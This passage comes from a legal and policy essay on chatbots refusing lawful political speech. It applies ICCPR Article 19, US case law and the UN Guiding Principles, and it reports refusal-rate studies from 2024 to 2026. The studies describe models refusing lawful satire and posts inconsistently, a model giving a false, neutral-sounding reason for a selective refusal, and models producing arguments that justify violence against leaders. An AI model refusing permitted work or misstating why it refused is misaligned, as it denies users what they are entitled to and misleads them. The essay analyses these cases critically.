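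Some American legislators want to apply these kinds of laws to AI more directly. A California State Assembly analysis describes a companion-chatbot bill whose covered harms include discrimination against a user on grounds such as race. Colorado's AI Act treats violations as breaches of the state's consumer protection act, with penalties of up to $20,000 each, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*.

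If outputs are no one's expression, the developer can also no longer easily object that an order to produce a poem its model refused to write compels the developer's speech. This would help a parliament that wanted chatbots to answer more questions, and equally a president who wanted them to praise him.

### Who caused the refusal?

If a statute orders chatbots to refuse satire, the state has restricted expression and must satisfy the three-part test. A statute can also cause refusals it does not order. FIRE warns that laws may give developers an incentive to suppress lawful outputs to avoid liability. If a law fines companies for outputs that "insult" the president, a cautious company may refuse every poem about him, including poems a court would have allowed. The user can reasonably blame the law for those refusals, even though the company made the decision.

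Informal pressure is harder to prove than a statute, but it is also harder for the state to justify, because Article 19(3) requires restrictions to be provided by law and a minister's telephone call does not meet that requirement. American courts also examine whether government pressure was behind a company's decision. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to be lenient about insurers' other violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment by using private companies to punish the association's advocacy.

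In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and several social media users complained that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs had not shown that this pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals that affected them. It did not decide whether the officials had gone too far. A chatbot user would also struggle to prove that government pressure caused a refusal if the company already disliked political satire before the minister called. FIRE proposes a law requiring federal officials to disclose their communications with online services, including chatbots, about moderating content. It hopes this would let users and developers see when officials try to influence what AI produces.

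Officials can also press a company to stop refusing. Three days before the government blacklisted Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to provide its services without restrictions, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The government later argued that the contract dispute involved no speech, but Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument, citing *Vullo*. The disputed limits were terms of use that Anthropic could not technically enforce, so the case did not decide whether a model's refusal is speech. But an official could use the same threats to make a developer remove a refusal rule.

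The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* (March 2026) asks Congress to stop the government from coercing AI providers. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) quotes the fuller wording, which would prevent officials from making providers "ban, compel, or alter content based on partisan or ideological agendas". The framework also asks Congress to give Americans a way to seek redress when agencies try to dictate what an AI platform provides. The proposal sensibly covers pressure to ban content as well as pressure to compel it, but an official who wanted to suppress satire could claim the motive was public order, not ideology.

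### The state's duty to protect users from private refusals

When a company refuses of its own accord, the user cannot bring an Article 19 claim against it, because only states promised to respect and ensure the treaty's rights. In paragraph 8 of its 2004 general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee says these obligations have no "direct horizontal effect", meaning they do not by themselves bind private parties in their dealings with one another. The Committee adds that the treaty is no substitute for domestic criminal and civil law.

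The same paragraph gives her an indirect route through the state's duty to protect people from private interference. A state may itself violate the treaty if it permits such interference or fails to exercise due diligence to prevent, punish, investigate or redress the harm. The UN Human Rights Committee repeated this duty for freedom of opinion and expression in paragraph 7 of its 2011 general comment. A report on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Responsibilities to Regulate and Adjudicate Corporate Activities* page concludes that the Committee applies the duty to every right that private actors can violate.

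The user would therefore begin in her national courts. If they could not help her, and her state had joined the Optional Protocol, she could complain to the Committee that the state had failed to protect her. She would need to show that the refusal had impaired her freedom of expression and that the state should have done more. She would almost certainly fail over a single poem, because the company's refusal leaves her as free to mock the president as she was before. The state's duty to act is much clearer when a gang beats up a journalist, because the attack stops him from reporting.

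The Committee supports the duty by citing *Gauthier v. Canada* (1999), which also suggests when a private refusal might matter more. Canada's Parliament limited full use of its press facilities to members of a private journalists' association, which denied full membership to Robert Gauthier, a newspaper publisher. The Committee found that Canada had violated Article 19, partly because Gauthier could not appeal to an independent body. The facilities belonged to Parliament, so the case does not give people a right to use private property. But it could help a welfare claimant if a ministry made a private chatbot the main source of official information about benefits and the chatbot refused to answer the claimant's questions.

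Ownership can make a state directly responsible for a company's decisions. In *Hertzberg*, the Committee attributed the broadcaster's decisions to Finland because the state held 90 per cent of the company and exercised specific control over it. A state that owned and controlled an AI developer could not easily dismiss refusals by the developer's models as private decisions.

The table shows how Article 19 would apply to each combination. "Full" scrutiny means the state must satisfy the three-part test. "Light" scrutiny means the Committee would ask whether the state had taken reasonable steps to protect the user. Where the table mentions staff, the company could usually make the claim itself under the European Convention or the First Amendment.

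| Whose expression is the output? | The company refuses freely | The state applies informal pressure | A law or order requires refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's | Staff may refuse. If the state orders them to comply, they can claim against the state. Full scrutiny. | Staff, against the state. Full scrutiny. |
| The user's | The user, against the state for failing to protect her means of expression. Light scrutiny. | The user, against the state, if she can prove the pressure. Full scrutiny. | The user, against the state. Full scrutiny. |
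| Protected for its recipients | The user, against the state for failing to protect her access to information. Light scrutiny. | The user and perhaps regular readers, against the state, if they can prove the pressure. Full scrutiny. | The user and perhaps regular readers, against the state. Full scrutiny. |
| No one's | No free-expression claim. The user may sue the company under consumer or discrimination law. Ordinary legal rules. | The user, against the state, if the pressure discriminates. The state must give reasonable and objective grounds under Article 26. | The user, against the state, if the law discriminates. The state must give reasonable and objective grounds under Article 26. |

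When the state is behind a refusal, it therefore matters little whether the poem counts as the developer's expression, the user's, or something protected for its recipients, except in deciding who can bring a complaint. The choice matters much more when the company refuses on its own.

### What strengthens or weakens scrutiny of a company's refusal

Whether the user has alternatives is likely to count heavily. In *Appleby v. United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a shopping centre refused to let campaigners collect signatures there against a plan to build on a playing field. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation, because the campaigners could still canvass in the old town centre, go door to door or approach the local press. But the Court said a state might have to intervene if a private owner's refusal prevented any effective exercise of free expression. A user whose chatbot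 refuses to write a satirical poem is in much the same position as the campaigners if she can quickly get one from another chatbot.

Other users have fewer practical alternatives than there are chatbots. The Council of Europe notes that people cannot easily move their chat history from one product to another, which locks them in. A novelist who has discussed her characters with one assistant for a year would lose a lot by switching. Users of a less common language may also have only one chatbot that writes well in it.

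The kind of service the company offers also matters. A bank's chatbot that handles lost cards has no reason to write about the president. Aswad's focus on general-purpose services is a sensible place to start, because a company that invites questions on every subject has more to explain when it excludes one. A specialised service may still need scrutiny within its own field, for instance if a legal-advice chatbot refuses to discuss claims against the government.

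A provider that dominates the market should face more scrutiny. The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to prevent private media groups from becoming so dominant that they harm the diversity of sources and views. If one company answered nine-tenths of a country's questions, its ban on satire would affect public debate almost as much as a statute. That would be a good reason to help competitors and make it easier for users to switch, but a weaker reason to let a ministry write the company's rules, because the government could also easily use a dominant chatbot for its own purposes.

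A hidden refusal is worse than an open one. If a chatbot tells a user that it does not write satire, she can go elsewhere. If it instead gives her a feeble poem and implies that it can do no better, she may give up. A chatbot that falsely tells a voter there are no corruption allegations against the president may also affect her opinion of him. A state could reasonably require the company to publish its refusal rules and to tell users when it applies one of them.

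In the United States such a requirement could itself count as compelled speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three standards that courts may use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default, and laws rarely survive it.
- The *Central Hudson* test for commercial speech requires a law to advance a substantial interest directly and to go no further than necessary.
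- The *Zauderer* test is the most lenient. It allows a state to require commercial disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, if they reasonably relate to a substantial interest.

Judges disagree about when each standard applies. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked a California law that made social media companies report on topics such as hate speech and misinformation, but it suggested that a state could require them to disclose their existing moderation policies. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal applied *Central Hudson* and refused to suspend another California law that requires disclosure of training data, although he thought xAI might still win its challenge. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. A duty to publish existing refusal rules would fit that advice much better than a duty to explain what makes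 satire harmful.

### When the developer's right and the user's right conflict

The answers can be combined because one law may affect several people. If parliament bans chatbot satire, the employee who wrote a rule allowing it, the user who asked for a satirical poem and the people who wanted to read the poem can all object. xAI already combines such claims, alleging that Colorado compels the company's speech and burdens users' speech rights, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

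The developer and the user have opposing interests when the developer itself does not want its chatbot to write satire. If parliament required every general-purpose chatbot to write lawful political satire on request, the user would welcome the law, but the developer would say that it compels speech.

An American court that regarded the refusal as expression would probably side with the company. In *Tornillo*, the Supreme Court did not let Florida override editors to make debate fairer, and *Moody* supports the same conclusion for social media feeds. The user's right to receive outputs would not help her much, because the First Amendment gives her no claim against a private company. The state would have a better chance if the court compared the chatbot to a place where others speak. In *PruneYard v. Robins* (1980), the Supreme Court let California require a shopping centre to admit students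 collecting signatures, partly because visitors were unlikely to attribute the students' views to the owner. But requiring the AI company's model to compose the poem would go further than requiring the owner to let the students in.

The ICCPR leaves more room to balance the two interests. The company has no right of its own under the treaty, although its staff may have one, and Article 19(3) allows restrictions that protect the rights of others. The state could argue that its law protects users' freedom to seek and receive ideas. It would still have to show that milder measures, such as making companies disclose their refusals or helping users move to a competitor, would not work. A general duty to write satire would probably fail that test as long as other chatbots will write the poem. A religious publisher that trained a chatbot to reflect its teachings would have an especially strong objection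 to such a duty.

European law has an intermediate approach for online platforms. Bassini points to Article 14(4) of the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes service providers consider the rights of everyone involved when they enforce restrictions in their terms. Whether and when the article covers a chatbot is debatable. A similar duty for chatbots could require a company to apply its no-satire rule consistently and hear complaints about mistakes, but still let it keep the rule.

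A state could more easily justify a duty to answer if it covered urgent facts and not opinions. During a flood, the state might require the dominant chatbot to give users official evacuation routes when they ask. This would involve little of the company staff's own expression, and a user who got no answer might not have time to look elsewhere.

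## By what standards have companies' refusals been judged?

When a company decides for itself that its chatbot will not write satire about the president, the user can rarely enforce Article 19 against it. Critics of such refusals rely instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and on a version of the three-part test adapted to company rules. Since 2024, researchers have also tested AI models with thousands of prompts to find out what the models refuse.

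### The UN Guiding Principles

The UN Human Rights Council unanimously endorsed the principles in 2011, according to the Council of Europe. Under them, states have a duty to protect people from abuses by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and people whose rights a company harms should have access to a remedy. The responsibility to respect human rights applies to every company, even where the state neglects its own duty.

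A company meets this responsibility mainly through due diligence, which includes checking whether its efforts to prevent harm have worked and reporting the results. For example, a developer might ask its model for satirical poems about forty heads of state. If the model refused to mock kings far more often than presidents, the developer could retrain it, repeat the test and publish both sets of figures. A company that has caused or contributed to harm should also help to put it right, for example through a complaints procedure.

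In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, a group of experts who review decisions about content on Meta's platforms, identifies two principles that matter to developers. Under Principle 23, a company that faces conflicting requirements should look for ways to honour human rights. If a government orders a developer to block satire, for example, the developer might confine the block to that country. Principle 19 covers harm that reaches people through a company's business relationships. If a newspaper builds an app on a developer's model and the app inherits the model's refusals, the developer shares responsibility for dealing with them.

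No court or treaty body enforces any of this as treaty law. A developer can also object that the principles concern harm to rights, and that declining to write one poem harms nobody's rights. That may be true of the poem, but due diligence covers potential as well as actual harm, so the developer still has to check whether its refusals could harm rights.

### Adapting the three-part test to company rules

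David Kaye had urged social media companies to apply human rights standards to their rules. The think tank The Future of Free Speech has extended the idea to chatbots. In the report that ranked national AI laws, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) also assessed eight developers' policies on hate speech and disinformation, adapting the test as follows:

- Legality: a public, detailed written policy takes the place of a law, and users should be able to tell from it what the company forbids and why.
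- Legitimacy: the policy should name an aim listed in Article 19(3), such as protecting reputations or public health.
- Necessity and proportionality: the company should show that it considered ways to serve that aim without restricting speech, chose the least intrusive one and checked that it worked.

The eight developers' policies did badly. Seven had rules on hate speech, but only Mistral AI defined the protected groups precisely enough, and none clearly explained its reasons for the restriction. Four gave an acceptable definition of disinformation, but none specified the harm that justified restricting it. The policies still did slightly better than those of the six chatbots examined in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024), none of which met any of these requirements.

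Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI received generous marks for necessity based on statements outside their policies about reducing refusals. Meta, for instance, reported that Llama 4 refused under 2 per cent of requests on debated topics, compared with 7 per cent for an earlier model. That reduction is welcome, but it does not show that Meta had found the least intrusive way to prevent hatred.

Legitimacy is the hardest part of the test to apply to a company. A state may restrict expression only for the aims listed in Article 19(3), but a company can have ordinary reasons that are not on the list. The maker of a bedtime-story app may refuse to generate gore because parents would stop paying for it. OpenAI lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the goals of its Model Spec, a reason no state could use to defend a ban on satire. Many reasonable company rules fail if critics insist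 on the treaty's list, but almost any rule passes if they accept commercial reasons. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues acknowledge these business incentives and limit their criticism to general-purpose models, accepting that a customer-service bot may need strict controls. It makes sense to ask a company for its real reason, whether or not the treaty lists it.

The legality requirement is easier to adapt to companies, but a usage policy mainly governs what users may do, while training largely determines what the model declines. In the 2024 study, ChatGPT refused eight of 28 prompts, but OpenAI's own tool for checking compliance with its policies flagged only one of the 28. Even a user who knew the policies well might not have predicted at least seven of the refusals. xAI had no policy on hate speech or disinformation, so the researchers marked those questions "not applicable", and the company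 still scored highest for its terms and policies. A state that censored people without a law would fail the legality requirement, but a company's lack of a rule can be harmless, though only if its model seldom refuses.

### What developers say about refusals

OpenAI publishes the most explicit commitment among the documents considered here. In February 2025, its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* endorsed the idea that AI should let people "explore, debate, and create without arbitrary restrictions". In March 2026, OpenAI added that it only imposes hard rules that could limit intellectual freedom "when we believe they are necessary". This resembles the necessity requirement in Article 19(3), except that OpenAI itself decides what is necessary. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model should write it without first making her justify the business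 ethically.

OpenAI's hard rules also require models to avoid behaviour that could violate laws. This requirement is sensible for fraud, but if it covered Thailand's law against insulting the king, it would rule out a good deal of satire. The Oversight Board notes that six leading developers, including OpenAI, tell users not to break local laws.

In mid-2025, other developers' policies were often vaguer. Anthropic prohibited promoting discrimination based on listed characteristics or "any other identifying trait". Google banned "hateful, or harmful activities" but said it might make exceptions, including for artistic work. DeepSeek prohibited "offensive" and "vulgar" content, which would cover many good political cartoons.

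Developers also disagree about whether a model should give political opinions. Anthropic aims to "train Claude to be politically even-handed", whereas xAI aims to "maximize" users' control, according to the Oversight Board. A chatbot that will not say whom it would vote for leaves the user free to say what she thinks. If it refuses to help her write a speech for her candidate, it affects her expression more directly and needs a stronger reason.

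### The tests of 2024 and 2025

In January 2024, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gave several chatbots the same 28 prompts. In ten, they asked for the arguments people make for a disputed view, and in the other eighteen they asked for a Facebook post defending or opposing one. The subjects included abortion, transgender women in women's sport and whether Covid-19 had leaked from a laboratory. They chose requests that were lawful but might offend people.

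On average, the five chatbots tested produced what the prompt asked for 59 per cent of the time, but only 39 per cent for Facebook posts. Four wrote a post supporting transgender women's participation in women's tournaments but refused to write one opposing it. Claude refused every Facebook post, including both of these, which made it the most restrictive of the five but also even-handed.

Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues repeated the exercise in August and September 2025, giving each of eight models 64 prompts and adding subjects such as Taiwan's status and responsibility for the war in Ukraine. They counted an answer as a refusal if the model declined or contradicted the request, but not if it complied and added counterarguments. The table gives the share of requests that each model accepted.

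| Model | Arguments | Facebook posts | All, 2025 | Same developer, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 100% | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 (Mistral AI) | 100% | 93% | 95% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 85% | 91% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 100% | 68% | 80% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 80% | 80% | Not tested |
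| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 100% | 58% | 73% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (Alibaba) | 75% | 40% | 53% | Not tested |

Google's and Anthropic's acceptance rates roughly doubled. The comparison is inexact because the researchers had added prompts and switched from the public chatbots to a programming interface. They tried twelve prompts per model through both and found no significant difference. They submitted each prompt only once, in English, and did not continue the conversation, so a second attempt might have gone differently.

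Only the two Chinese models refused to set out arguments, every time on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. Such refusals would be expected given China's rules on outputs, but the test cannot show whether a company was complying with the law or being cautious by its own choice.

A model can also answer a request while arguing against it, which The Future of Free Speech calls "soft moderation." In 2024, the chatbot Pi answered a question about the case against transgender women's participation with 55 words on the arguments and 92 words rebutting them, and the researchers accepted the answer. The Future of Free Speech reports modest evidence of soft moderation in 2025. It attributes this to companies' design choices, reasoning that the models' training data probably do not differ much. That is plausible, but no developer had disclosed its training data in enough detail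 for outsiders to check.

These scores measure how readily a model produces what it is asked for. They do not count violations of anyone's rights, because the researchers did not need to publish the posts they requested. But the scores help show whether users had alternatives. In 2025, a user whose Facebook post Claude refused to write could usually have got it from Grok, Llama or Mistral's model.

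### The Oversight Board's test of political satire

In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from six developers with requests that included a satirical limerick about a ruler and a protest flyer criticising one. The requests covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place the targets were a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government. The researchers repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 responses, including answers to questions about political opinions and violence. They counted a limerick as a refusal if it contained no criticism.

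For the limericks and flyers together, the models refused 14 per cent of requests about the permissive places and 34 per cent about the restrictive ones. The models varied widely:

- Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30 per cent of those about restrictive ones.
- Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls Claude Sonnet 4, refused 16 per cent and 59 per cent.
- GPT-5.2 refused 23 per cent and 24 per cent.
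- Grok 4 Fast refused none in either group.

The queries came from Australia, where mocking the Thai king is legal. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Oversight Board, spoke of "extended censorship by proxy that goes across borders", as quoted in The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. The phrase suggests that a government was behind the refusals, which the test could not establish. The Board says the pattern might come from training data, later training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of these. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, which protects speech well, compared with 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. These refusals may reflect the sensitivity of the subject more than any restrictive law.

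Some refusals may also have had a good reason. The flyer prompt referred to a protest in the country concerned, and someone who hands out such a flyer in Saudi Arabia could go to prison. A limerick requested from Australia carries much less risk. The models generally refused flyers more often than poems, but the headline figures combine the two, so they overstate how often the models refused satire alone.

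The models' explanations were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make flyers against President Erdogan in four attempts out of five, saying in one reply that it could not target any political figure, "regardless of country". It then produced all five flyers against President Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who believed the explanation would think the developer had a neutral rule. This is a serious failure by the standard of legality, because the user can neither predict the refusal nor learn the real reason for it. The Board asks developers to tell users when a law, a company policy or government pressure has influenced an output, and to publish how they respond to government requests, but it can make binding recommendations only to Meta.

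The Board tested the underlying models with the cloud companies' extra filters switched off, so people using the finished chatbots might have had different results. Developers have also released newer models since March 2026.

### Too many refusals or too few

A low refusal rate is not always a good result. The Board also asked models for reasoned arguments that violence against particular leaders and institutions was justified. Gemini 3 Flash supplied them 46 per cent of the time, sometimes invoking "tyrannicide". Grok 4 accepted every request in the 2025 test, but its developer's chatbot had praised Hitler that July. The prompts in that test were lawful by design, so it could reveal excessive caution but not excessive permissiveness.

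The Council of Europe warns about filters that amount to censorship, and also cautions that neglected moderation can help discrimination and hate speech spread. It recommends assessing a safeguard's effect on expression before introducing it, and asks for protection against over-compliance, a company's tendency to block more than the law requires. It also points to a considerable gap in the monitoring of undue restrictions on expression, which studies of companies' refusals have begun to fill.

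The Council's proposed remedies include a meaningful explanation of how the system operates, access to alternative products and collective redress for harm to society. It would also let regulators suspend a product until the company corrects it, a power that a president could abuse against a chatbot whose outputs mock him. Collective redress suits refusals better than individual claims do. Hardly anyone would go to court over a single refusal, but a model that regularly refuses to criticise certain governments may affect every app built on it.
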